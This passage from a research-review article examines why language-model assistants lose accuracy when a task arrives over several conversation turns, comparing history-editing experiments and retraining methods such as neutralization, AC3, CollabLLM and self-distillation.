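Nobody appears to have published a sharded test of a base model either. All 15 models in the Laban experiment were assistants. This is a serious omission, because a base model's result would show whether the multi-turn gap exists before any assistant training.

A base model is hard to test this way because it may not stop at the end of its turn. Given the question about when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, it may answer, go on to write the user's next message, or continue with a story about Jay. Its score on complete tasks may also be so low that it can't fall much further in conversation. A few example conversations in the prompt would make its responses more consistent, but they would also influence the result, because examples with clarifying questions and corrected answers would teach the behaviour being tested and examples without them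 would discourage it.

The problem of turns is manageable. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gave base models a plain transcript of a dialogue and had them write the next utterance, then compared them with their instruction-tuned versions. The utterances were the user's, but the same approach should work for an assistant. A fair experiment could run as follows:

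1. Take a base model and its public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and verifiable-reward training, such as the Tülu 3 series.
2. Give every checkpoint the same plain transcript with speaker labels, and cut off its reply at the next label. Begin with a few solved single-message tasks to show the answer format, but no conversations.
3. Write the user's messages in advance and put them in a logical order, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues did, so that every checkpoint receives the same ones.
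4. Use only tasks that all the checkpoints usually solve in CONCAT, and grade only the final reply.
5. Run each conversation once with the model's own earlier replies in the context and once without them.

The last step would show whether commitment to earlier answers grows with training. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses a similar control in a sharded benchmark that could also measure failure to ask. It labels each of 1,661 points in 423 conversations by whether the user has supplied enough information by then. In about a fifth of the original conversations, the user had done so early, so the number of turns alone doesn't determine when a model should answer. Researchers could count how often each checkpoint answers too soon and how often it delays answering when it has enough information.

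Suppose the base model scored 80 in CONCAT and 48 in the sharded conversation, and the finished assistant scored 95 and 57. Both scores would have dropped by 40%, so assistant training would not have created the gap. If the base model's score fell only from 80 to 72, a 10% drop, later training would be responsible for most of the assistant's drop, and the checkpoint where the drop grew most would show which stage to examine. A result in between seems most likely, because the base models in these studies already timed their questions poorly and often repeated their answers, and later training usually made both problems somewhat worse.

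## What happens when the conversation history is edited

Researchers can test some of these explanations without retraining a model, by editing the text of a conversation and having the model write its last reply again. Suppose an assistant still answers "3 hours" after the user says that Jay's snowballs melt. It may have lost track of what the user said, the conversation may have grown too long, or its own earlier answer may be biasing the new one. Researchers can test each possibility with a different edit.

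| Edit | Likely cause if the last reply improves |
|---|---|
| Repeat the user's messages at the end | Forgetting what the user said |
| Replace the assistant's replies with a short placeholder | The content of the replies, or the length they add |
| Replace the replies with filler of the same length | The content of the replies |

### Restating the user's messages

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating the user's words. In RECAP, the user sends one more message at the end of the sharded conversation, restating every piece. In SNOWBALL, each message repeats all the earlier pieces and adds a new one. SNOWBALL is more realistic, because a system talking to a real person can't predict which message will be the last. The table shows average scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

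| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| CONCAT | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| SHARDED | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| RECAP | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| SNOWBALL | 61.8 | 65.3 |

RECAP recovered about half of the loss between CONCAT and SHARDED, 47% for GPT-4o-mini and 55% for GPT-4o. If a full restatement eliminates forgetting, then forgetting explains at most about half of the loss. The last message in RECAP contains the same facts as the only message in CONCAT, but it comes after a conversation. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in RECAP than in CONCAT, and GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower.

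Even half is probably too much to attribute to forgetting. Because only the best attempt counts, the extra one in RECAP can only raise the score. SNOWBALL adds no attempt, though its last message is just as complete, and it recovered only about a fifth of GPT-4o's loss and a third of GPT-4o-mini's. (The paper's own summary gives 15–20%, which fits only GPT-4o.)

Restating the question works better in some systems that search for documents at each turn. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* reports that it nearly closed the gap for some search methods but not for others. This recovery doesn't show that the model had forgotten anything, because a restated question can also lead the search to better documents.

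### Removing the assistant's replies

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested three models on 48 of the Laban mathematics problems. At each turn, the model received all the user's messages so far, either with or without its own earlier replies. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 problems with its replies and 43 without them, and Mistral-7B solved 3 with them and 17 without. Llama 4 Scout solved 41 with them and 46 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across the three models, only the version without replies succeeded in 34 cases, and only the version with them succeeded in 5.

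Earlier replies can pull a model towards a wrong answer, but they can also keep it waiting for information it already has. In this experiment, each reply had to end with either an answer or a notice that the model needed more information. Mistral-7B often gave that notice again on the last turn, when it had every fact, but it tended to answer when its earlier replies were removed from the context.

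As Şenol points out, removing the replies also shortens the context and moves the user's messages closer together. The comparison therefore measures the total effect of keeping the replies, which could include some effect of length.

### Replacing replies with "Acknowledged"

The largest experiment of this kind covers newer models and all six Laban tasks. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 627 instructions through GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B at temperature zero. They then took each finished sharded conversation, kept the user's messages unchanged, and replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". The same model generated a new final reply, and only that reply counted towards the score. The researchers call this neutralization.

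Over 2,973 conversations, neutralization raised the average score from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of .027 (95% confidence interval .013 to .041).

The same models scored an average of 18.6 points lower in the sharded conversation than with the single message: 13.7 (Luna), 16.4 (Grok), 19.3 (GPT-4o), 21.1 (DeepSeek) and 22.4 (Qwen). Neutralization therefore closed about 15% of the gap, with a confidence interval of 7% to 22%. This is far less than one would expect from the study of contextual inertia, in which GPT-4o classified 70–90% of errors as caused by earlier replies.

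The average combines large effects in opposite directions. DeepSeek scored 14.9 points lower without its earlier replies. For the overall average gain to be 2.7 points, the other four models must have gained an average of about 7 points, or roughly 40% of their gap. Adopting the 40% figure would be too generous, since it leaves out a model because of its result, but it shows how much the 15% depends on which models are tested.

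The result depends even more on the task. Neutralization raised tool-call scores by 22.3 points and lowered code scores by 13.3. Scores on the five tasks other than tool calls fell by about a point on average, so the overall gain comes entirely from tool calls.

The gain on tool calls may come from how the tasks are scored. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), which uses the same tasks, points out that an assistant may reasonably leave out calls it has already written in an earlier reply, even though the score counts only the last reply. With the earlier replies gone, the model has to write out the full set of calls. If this explains the gain, neutralization improved the score without freeing the model from any mistaken assumption.

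The loss on code is easier to understand. The earlier replies contain drafts of the program, so an edit that removes a bad assumption also removes any correct code. Li and colleagues don't explain DeepSeek's loss. One possible reason is that the placeholder isn't neutral. The model may continue the pattern of one-word replies and respond too briefly to the last message.

On the four pass-or-fail tasks, neutralization turned 303 of 595 failures (51%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these outcomes would have changed by chance if the conversations had been rerun without the edit, but the paper reports no such rerun. This doesn't bias the average effect, since random changes in both directions should cancel out. But it does mean that fewer than half of the failures can be attributed to earlier replies with certainty.

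### What replaying the conversation leaves out

Keeping the user's messages fixed makes the comparison clean, but it creates conversations nobody would have. Suppose the assistant asked whether any snowballs melt, and the user replied "yes, two every 15 minutes". After neutralization, the question is gone and the answer is hard to interpret. Problems like this would make neutralization look less helpful than it is. But a real user who received "Acknowledged" four times in a row would probably have written something different.

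The effect of a repair can depend on what the user knows when responding. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) tests methods that mask earlier updates in a failed conversation and then resume asking questions. The paper's adaptive method had the lowest average cost of recovery in all four areas tested when the simulated user could read the conversation, but in only two when the user had just the goal and the current question.

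About 85% of the average gap remained after neutralization. Li and colleagues had no CONCAT condition, so the effect of rewording has to be estimated. If rewording lowers the single-message score by about 5%, as in the original Laban experiment, it explains roughly 4 of the 18.6 points. The loss of useful drafts must account for some more.

The rest of the gap suggests that models do worse when an instruction is spread over several messages, even when none of their own replies come in between. A model may treat the latest message as the whole request. Told that two snowballs melt, it may respond to that without returning to the original question. RECAP would help with this problem but neutralization would not, so the two edits may close different parts of the gap.

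### Matching the length

Neutralization shortens the conversation, so Li and colleagues ran a version that kept the length the same by repeating "Acknowledged" until each placeholder had as many words as the reply it replaced. To choose the conversations fairly, they picked 10 for each combination of model and task before running the test. Of these, 264 were usable.

In this subset, the short placeholder raised scores by .069 and the length-matched one by .068, with a confidence interval of about ±.04 on the difference. Shortening the history therefore explains little or none of the benefit, and the content of the replies matters instead. Both effects are larger than the .027 in the full set because the subset is different, so the full set gives a better estimate of the effect's size.

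This result doesn't rule out length as a partial cause. Hundreds of repetitions of one word are easy to ignore, and ordinary text might distract the model more. The conversations were also short by current standards, so the test doesn't cover chats that last for hours.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used more natural filler. They had a language model check GPT-5.2's replies in 150 real conversations for material wrongly carried over from earlier replies, which they call context pollution. It flagged 104 of 729 turns. In one example, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked to use another method, t-SNE, instead. The new code kept a UMAP setting, which caused a bug.

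The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with Wikipedia passages or unrelated code of the same length and regenerated the flagged replies. All 96 cases of pollution in the three most common categories disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reply can hardly carry over a mistake from text that is no longer there. The test shows that length alone doesn't produce these particular errors, but it doesn't measure whether the new replies were correct.

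### Editing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues also looked for the individual replies that made the model do worse. They selected 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the single message. In each, they replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages, and had the model write its later replies again. They repeated this for every reply except the last and got 1,440 usable results.

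At least one such edit raised the final score in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%). Among the 157 with pass-or-fail tasks, at least one edit turned failure into success in 76 (48.4%). But in the average conversation, 57.6% of single edits made no difference, 31.5% helped and 10.8% hurt. Replies near the end were no more likely to matter than earlier ones.

The 48.4% can't be read as the share of failures that a single bad reply caused. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, so on pass-or-fail tasks a new run could only match or improve the score. Each conversation also got about six new runs, one per edited reply. If a failed conversation had just a 10% chance of succeeding when run again without any edit, six runs would produce at least one success 47% of the time. Even among 60 of the strongest effects, 17 changed direction or vanished in at least one of three runs.

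*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* includes a smaller study with the missing control. The researchers took 111 passages from the assistant's replies in 30 sharded conversations and ran the last turn many times with and without each passage. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 points on average. But 16 passages changed accuracy by at least 25 points, up or down, compared with about nine expected by chance. A few passages therefore seem to matter a great deal, though most have little effect.

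It is also unclear how a system could identify which replies to remove without trying every edit. Li and colleagues examined the internal activations of Qwen3-14B and found that the model's level of attention to a reply didn't distinguish replies worth removing from those whose removal made no difference.

### Dropping replies from real chats

In real conversations, unlike sharded ones, users change the subject, ask for revisions and comment on what the assistant wrote. Huang and colleagues took 350 real conversations from two public collections and had four models generate each reply again with different parts of the history. They then used GPT-5 to compare the results with replies generated from the full history. GPT-5's quality judgments matched a human's in 74 of the 80 comparisons checked.

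| History kept | Models with quality close to or above full history |
|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 3 of 4 |
| Only the previous message and reply | 3 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing but the current message | 0 of 4 |

The researchers counted a model as close if the difference was small, so some slight losses count as ties. Still, models evidently need much less of their history than they usually get. Omitting every reply mostly did some harm, but in sharded mathematics it recovered part of the accuracy the same models had lost.

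The replies in these logs came from other, often stronger assistants. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with histories that each model had written itself, two of the four models did better without the replies. A model apparently benefits less from its own earlier replies than from those of a stronger model.

The effect of omitting earlier replies also depends on how much users rely on them. GPT-5 sorted the users' later messages into three groups. New requests that made sense without the earlier conversation made up 36.4%, follow-ups with specific feedback 30.5%, and follow-ups without it 33.1%. Omitting the replies made little difference for new requests and did the most harm for follow-ups.

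### When users refer back

*Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) gives an invented example of a message that would be unclear if the assistant's earlier replies were omitted. A user asks for a travel laptop, adds a budget and a requirement that it run Linux, rejects one suggestion, and then asks "Which is better?" The user's messages contain the budget and the Linux requirement, but the two laptops being compared may appear only in the assistant's replies.

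*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* treats this as the main limit on omission. It calls a turn self-contained if the user's messages alone are enough to answer it, and referential if the answer depends on the assistant's earlier replies. Sharded tasks are self-contained by design, so omission succeeds on them partly because of how the benchmark was built.

Agents are at the other extreme, because removing their earlier replies also removes the results of their tool calls. The researchers tested three models on 19 customer-service tasks in which an agent has to diagnose a telephone problem by running checks. With the full history, the models succeeded on 68.4%, 70.2% and 78.9% of attempts. Without it, all three failed every attempt. Each agent lost the results of its checks as soon as it had them, so it repeated the same checks until it ran out of steps.

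A practical system would thus need to predict when an earlier reply still matters. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to do this from the user's message and the conversation. Using it preserved more than 99% of the full-history performance but cut token use by only 13%. Its predictions were not very accurate, with an F1 score of 0.61 out of 1.

### Rebuilding the request

Instead of choosing which replies to keep, a system can write the request out again and start from there. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* proposes a method called AC3, which works as follows:

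1. A separate language model reads only the user's messages and writes a complete statement of the task.
2. It then compares the assistant's replies with that statement and lists what was right and what was wrong.
3. If it finds a problem, the system replaces the conversation with the statement, the work that was right and the user's latest message.

This combines the two kinds of edit by restating the user's words and removing the assistant's. The researchers tested it on all 107 Laban database tasks with GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant.

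| What the assistant receives | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.1% |
| User's messages joined in one message | 63.6% |
| User's messages, replies omitted | 69.2% |
| Request rebuilt by AC3 | 75.7% |
| Faithful summary of the history | 47.7–53.3% |

Just omitting the assistant's replies did at least as well as joining the messages, so for this model and task the replies could account for the whole gap. In Li and colleagues' experiment, replacing the replies with "Acknowledged" raised database scores by only 3.6 points, and the true effect could have been zero. The two experiments used different models and prompts, and deleting a reply is not the same as replacing it, so no single percentage is likely to describe the harm that earlier replies do.

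The faithful summary is the most informative comparison because it shortens the history while keeping its content. It didn't help, even though it used more computation than AC3. None of the 340 summaries identified an error by the assistant, so the errors stayed in the context in shorter form. The one-sentence summaries in real chats may have worked better because they were too short to include the details that cause trouble.

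In the study of individual passages, however, AC3 removed every useful passage along with all the harmful ones it could have removed, keeping only 5 of 66. Its benefit comes from the rebuilt request, so it depends on the user having stated the task. On the telephone problems, where much of the information came from tools, AC3 scored 7 to 12 points below the full history, although the differences could be due to chance.

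Part of its advantage on mathematics may also come from the separate model solving the problem. In one set of tests, 47% of the statements written for mathematics problems already contained the answer, and the other statements produced no gain. Statements written for code or database queries almost never contained the answer, and the gains on those tasks persisted.

Rebuilding the history can help most when a program keeps the record. Şenol tested three models in 100-turn conversations. In each turn, the user reported changes to something like a budget or a warehouse's stock and asked a question. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after the twentieth. When an exact record of the current state replaced the history, accuracy over the whole conversation was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The record shortens the context, removes the model's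 earlier errors and supplies the correct totals, so this comparison can't show which of these changes mattered.

### Telling a model to ignore the history

Telling the model to disregard the bad parts of the history seldom works, though it would be simpler than editing them out. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested this with conversations in which the user had pressed a false claim. Telling the model to start afresh and having the user withdraw the claim each restored normal answers in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Deleting the history restored them in all 14. The harmful text here came from the user, as did the rejected suggestions in Intent-Eval, so earlier text from the user can affect the model's answers, as its own replies can.

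A model that reviews someone else's conversation has the same difficulty. When AC3 let the separate model read the assistant's replies while it wrote out the task, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on mathematics, from 53% to 11% on code and from 32% to 8% on database queries. These were single runs on about 20 hard tasks each, but the drops are large. Telling the model to rely only on what the user had said didn't make up the difference.

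Laban and colleagues suggest that users who are stuck ask the assistant to consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation. Starting again with the full request is sound advice, but the assistant's summary may include its wrong assumptions. Users can avoid this by copying their own messages instead.

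## What retraining for conversation changes

Editing the conversation history helps only while the edit is in place, whereas retraining changes the model itself. If further training closes the multi-turn gap without a new architecture, the existing architecture doesn't rule out good conversation. But that wouldn't show what caused the gap, because retraining could make up for a habit learned in preference training, a habit learned in pretraining, or a bias that comes from the architecture.

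Retraining that fixes a model's poor performance in conversation is good evidence of what the model was missing. If adding one thing to training closes the gap between multi-turn and single-message performance, the model must already have had everything else it needed. Existing methods add a reward that accounts for later turns, a reward for waiting or asking questions, or the model's own answers to the same tasks given in a single message.

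A simple measure of success is the share of the original gap that training closes:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}}}{F-S_{\text{before}}}$$

$S$ is the score in sharded conversations and $F$ is the original model's score on single messages. If $F$ is 80 and training raises $S$ from 50 to 65, it has closed half of the 30-point gap.

### Rewards that count later turns

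Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer replies that lead to good conversations. Write $h$ for the conversation so far, $g$ for the user's goal, $m$ for the model's next reply and $f$ for a possible continuation. The reward for the reply is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\big]$$

where $R^*$ scores the whole conversation. The researchers estimate this average as follows:

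1. The model writes a candidate reply.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with goal $g$, and the conversation continues for up to $w$ more turns.
3. A program scores the result for success at the task, adds a language model's rating of how engaging it was, and subtracts a penalty for length.
4. The average score over the sampled continuations becomes the reward for the reply.

The number $w$ is the reward horizon. Setting it to zero keeps the reward's components the same but calculates them from the immediate reply alone.

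The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version trained with DPO during live simulated conversations.

| Model | Document editing (similarity to target) | Code (tests passed) | Hard mathematics (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Retrained | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the better baseline, but the absolute gains are only 2 to 4 points. Conversations also became shorter, by about 1,000 tokens in mathematics.

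The researchers also varied the horizon on document editing. Rewards that took into account the next one to three turns worked better than three rewards based only on the immediate reply, including the one with $w=0$. This fairly directly supports the claim that a short horizon does harm, because the training was otherwise much the same.

One example in the paper shows how the harm could arise. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words, but doesn't say how to treat capitals or very common words. One candidate reply is a program that makes these choices without asking, and the other is a set of questions. A language model judging immediate helpfulness preferred the program, while the reward with a longer horizon was much higher for the questions. This is a single example, and the judge is not a commercial assistant's reward model, but its preference matches what the argument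 about rewarding one reply at a time predicts.

The retrained model asked more clarifying questions on Abg-CoQA, a test it had not trained for, which contains both ambiguous and clear questions. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%. It also did so on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%, so the training led to more unnecessary questions. But the gap between the two rates grew from about 7 percentage points to 25, which means the model had learned something about when to ask.

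Wu and colleagues also had 201 paid participants write a document with the original model, the prompted one or the retrained one. Participants using the retrained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the original and took 10.4% less time. Those using the prompted model took the longest, as it often asked needless questions. But one participant complained that the retrained model asked for information they had already given.

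The same training did not help in sharded conversations. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested CollabLLM on them, its accuracy barely changed, going from 44.3% to 43.3% on mathematics and from 22.3% to 21.4% on code. They were comparing it with their own method, which had an advantage because they had trained it on sharded mathematics. But the result makes sense, because the simulated user supplies every fact whether or not the assistant asks, so asking more questions helps little unless the model also uses the facts better.

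*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) also extends preference training beyond single replies, but does so by having raters compare two whole conversations, since only the whole conversation shows whether the user reached the goal. Training on these comparisons can reward an early question that leads to a good ending. But it would not remove the bias in the earlier example, where raters voted 7–3 for the guess even after seeing both conversations to the end. Numerical rewards like those of Wu and colleagues can avoid that problem with PPO, which uses the size of the rewards, but DPO uses only their ranking.

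### Rewards for waiting or asking

A more direct approach is to reward a model for not answering when it lacks information. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained on a mix of two kinds of sharded conversation. The model earns a reward for answering correctly when the user has given every piece of the instruction, and for declining to answer when pieces are still missing. Training starts with instructions split into a few pieces and moves to more pieces once the model does well enough.

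After retraining, models kept 75.1% of their single-message score in sharded conversations, up from 62.6%, which closes about a third of the gap. The rate at which they correctly declined to answer rose from 33.5% to 73.4%.

An experiment on Qwen3-1.7B in the 2025 version of *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* shows the same imbalance. The model learned to wait much more easily than it learned to finish the task. Training without a gradual increase in difficulty raised the score for declining to answer from 23.0 to 57.8, but raised the share of the single-message score that the model kept only from 58.8% to 63.2%. Adding the gradual increase brought these to 68.4 and 71.9%.

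Waiting also helps only in some cases. Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that it can't help when a user states a complete problem with a wrong number and corrects it later. The model has good reason to answer the first message, so it must be able to revise its answer after the correction.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, reward particular questions instead of waiting in general. They start with an ordinary question and have a language model remove details that affect the answer. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. A checklist records what is missing. During training, a larger model plays the user, revealing only what the assistant asks for, and scores each turn:

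| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers when it should be gathering information | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Gives a correct answer on the final turn | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong answer on the final turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the final turn | −2.0 |

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way on mathematical and medical questions, and reported better accuracy and more complete questioning, including in areas outside the training data. On their benchmark, AskBench, a model has to ask to get the facts, so it tests failure to ask more directly than the sharded experiment does. But an early answer earns a reward of −2.0 even if it is correct, so the model can't learn from these rewards which questions aren't worth the user's time.

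The reward also depends on what its designers consider a good question. AskBench gives the highest reward for covering everything at once. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant to question the user before a long research task, and its formatting reward is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two and 0 for more. After initial training on fixed dialogues, the assistant repeated itself, asked irrelevant questions and responded rigidly to what the user said, so imitating good questions was evidently not enough to teach it to take the replies into account. The researchers then added training with a simulated user who responds to the model's own questions.

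### The model as its own teacher

Models do well when the same facts arrive together, so their own single-message answers can serve as a target. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call these answers single-turn anchors. They first collect conversations in which a model does worse than it would with the full instruction $x$ in one message. The model then writes several final replies to each conversation, and GRPO reinforces the better ones. For a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens, the reward is

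$$R=R_v+\alpha R_s,\qquad R_s=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)^{1/n}$$

$R_v$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. $R_s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, would give to the reply's tokens given the full instruction at once. The weight $\alpha$ is one divided by the number of replies in the group, so that correctness still counts for more than how likely the original model would be to produce the reply.

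If a reply has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 given Jay's full snowball problem, $R_s$ is 0.9. If one of those tokens is instead the "3" in "3 hours", with a probability of 0.01, $R_s$ falls to 0.29. The reward thus trains the model not to give an answer that it would hardly ever give with all the facts in one message.

The researchers trained four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics. The table shows their accuracy on sharded mathematics problems. It includes results after ordinary GRPO, which uses the same kind of conversation but rewards only correct answers.

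| Model | Before | Ordinary GRPO | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8% | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2% | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0% | 60.8% | 64.9% |

Ordinary GRPO produced more than half of the gain in every case. As with the "try again" training, practice in revising seems to account for much of the improvement. When the user corrected wrong numbers instead of adding facts, the anchors changed the result by only between −1.4 and +2.0 points compared with ordinary GRPO.

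The models also improved by 4 to 18 points on sharded code, although the training contained none. In a separate test with a simulated user, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 44.3% to 65.4% on sharded mathematics and fell from 78.2% to 75.4% on single messages. The trained models still stayed close to their earlier replies when those were sound, but less so when they were bad, so they had apparently learned to use their earlier replies selectively rather than ignore them.

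### Copying the distribution, not only the answer

A reward gives the model one number for a whole reply. Self-distillation gives it a target for every token, because the model learns to match the probabilities that a copy of itself produces under better conditions. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, do this in two stages:

1. They fine-tune the model on sharded conversations in which it puts off answering or asks for a missing detail until the user has given everything. The final answers come mostly from its own correct answers to the joined pieces (CONCAT).
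2. The model then goes through new sharded conversations, writing its own intermediate replies. A frozen copy of the original model receives the joined pieces and writes the final answer. The trained model learns to give that answer's tokens the same probabilities in the conversation as the copy gives them in the single message.

The second stage minimises the average difference between the two sets of probabilities:

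$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathrm{JS}(p_t,q_t)$$

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\big(p\,\|\,\tfrac{p+q}{2}\big)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\big(q\,\|\,\tfrac{p+q}{2}\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the copy's distribution over the next token and $q_t$ is the trained model's. The loss is zero when the two distributions match at every step. The copy gets a complete request instead of the conversation, much as the assistant behind the Mediator does, but only during training.

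The table shows the results on school mathematics.

| Model | CONCAT, before → after | Sharded, before → after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 → 52.6 | 39.2 → 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 → 72.3 | 44.7 → 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 → 82.6 | 58.9 → 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 → 77.8 | 54.4 → 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4-14B | 89.4 → 88.0 | 61.2 → 82.4 | 75% |

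Retraining made the smallest model better at conversation but worse at single messages, where it lost 7.6 points. The larger models lost at most 4.4 points, and those losses could be due to chance.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage alone raised the sharded score from 44.7 to 55.6, and the second added another 16 points. The second stage added only 4 points when it used ready-made intermediate replies instead of the model's own, so most of its gain depended on practice with the model's own replies in the context. Simply telling the five models to wait until they had every necessary value lowered the scores of three.

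Part of the improvement comes from attempting an answer more often, which has little to do with abandoning wrong answers. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B finished 22.2% of its conversations without attempting an answer, even though the user had given every fact. Training cut this to 3.3%. If the model would have solved those problems at its usual single-message rate, attempting them accounts for about half of its 27-point gain. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B gives less than a fifth.

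### Learning without the earlier replies

*MAIGO* describes a version aimed at the model's own replies. During a conversation, the model being trained writes its $t$th reply from the first context below, while the copy that provides the target probabilities has only the second:

$$(u_1,a_1,\dots,u_{t-1},a_{t-1},u_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(u_1,\dots,u_{t-1},u_t)$$

The $u$ terms are the user's messages and the $a$ terms are the assistant's replies. The trained model therefore learns to respond as if its earlier replies were absent. For the final answer, the copy also receives a restatement of the whole task.

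With this training, Qwen2.5-7B's average score in sharded conversations over mathematics, tool calls, database queries and code rose from 52.8 to 66.1. Its single-message average fell only slightly, from 79.3 to 78.6, and no task lost more than 2.3 points. Training therefore closed about half of the gap between the two averages. The sharded score for tool calls rose most, from 17.8 to 46.8. Targets for the intermediate replies contributed 4.5 points of the average gain, so most of the gain came from learning to give a better final answer.

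The researchers also replayed the original model's conversations with its earlier replies deleted. Accuracy rose by 37.7 points on tool calls, 17.8 on mathematics and about 5 on each of the other two tasks. Retraining produced a similar pattern, which suggests that it worked at least partly by weakening the influence of those replies. In mathematics, the retrained model's lead grew from 12 points to 17 when the researchers checked final replies directly, without the language model that normally extracts the answer, so a better answer format doesn't explain the gain.

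Intent-OPSD, the training method that accompanies Intent-Eval, extends self-distillation to users who change their minds. Chen, Chen and colleagues give the copy the original task if the user rejected a change and the revised task if the user accepted it. The model being trained gets the whole dialogue, and only its final answer counts towards the loss. They compared Intent-OPSD with SFT on the copy's correct answers, using the same conversations. The table shows averages over four models and four kinds of task.

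| Conversation | Before | SFT | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task spread over several turns | 46.10% | 55.57% | 59.42% |
| With two added questions | 42.71% | 51.83% | 55.55% |
| With an accepted change | 40.96% | 43.03% | 50.93% |
| With a rejected change | 31.46% | 39.13% | 38.57% |
| All four | 40.31% | 47.39% | 51.12% |

The same four models averaged 84.9% on the original single messages, so Intent-OPSD closed only about a third of the basic gap. It did no better than SFT on rejected changes, and Qwen3-8B's score on them in mathematics fell from 37.9% to 23.3%. Models also make mistakes with rejected changes within a single message, so learning to handle information spread over several turns may not solve this problem. The paper gives no single-message scores after training, so it is unknown whether training lowered them.

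### What self-teaching rules out

Self-teaching trains a model to do in conversation what it can already do with a single message. It is the most informative kind of retraining because it adds no human preferences and almost no new knowledge of the task. If it closes most of the gap between conversation and single-message performance, the model wasn't missing the ability to solve the task.

These methods use some outside help. Language models split up the tasks, and most of the methods use correct answers to choose suitable training problems. In *Found in Conversation*, GPT-4o-mini also wrote the replies that put off answering. But when Llama-3.1-8B wrote those replies itself, it reached 70.1% after training, compared with 71.7% using GPT-4o-mini's replies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues likewise got about the same result when they dropped the reward for correct answers and kept only the anchor.

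The results are strong evidence against the claim that token-by-token generation makes commitment unavoidable, because the retrained models still generate text that way, with their own earlier replies in the context. The results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the conversations lack necessary information, since the user reveals the same facts as before. Part of the intent-mismatch argument could still be right, because the model may be learning how this particular simulated user communicates, for example that a new fact after an answer usually means the answer was wrong.

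The anchor method and Intent-OPSD improve recovery even though they train only the final reply and look no further ahead. Ordinary GRPO with the same horizon also improves it. To recover better, the models needed practice with suitable conversations and a good target for the last reply, but not a reward for later turns. CollabLLM's longer horizon produced more questions but no better recovery in sharded conversations. The training data also differed, but these results are what one would expect if a short reward horizon contributes to models' failure to ask questions and has much less to do with their failure to recover.

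These results suggest that the models would probably have had a much smaller gap if developers had included such practice from the start, but they don't show where the bad habits came from. To learn more about that, researchers could apply the same retraining to checkpoints from before and after preference training. If preference training strengthened the habits, the later checkpoint should start with a larger gap and need more retraining to close it.

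### Asking without using the reply

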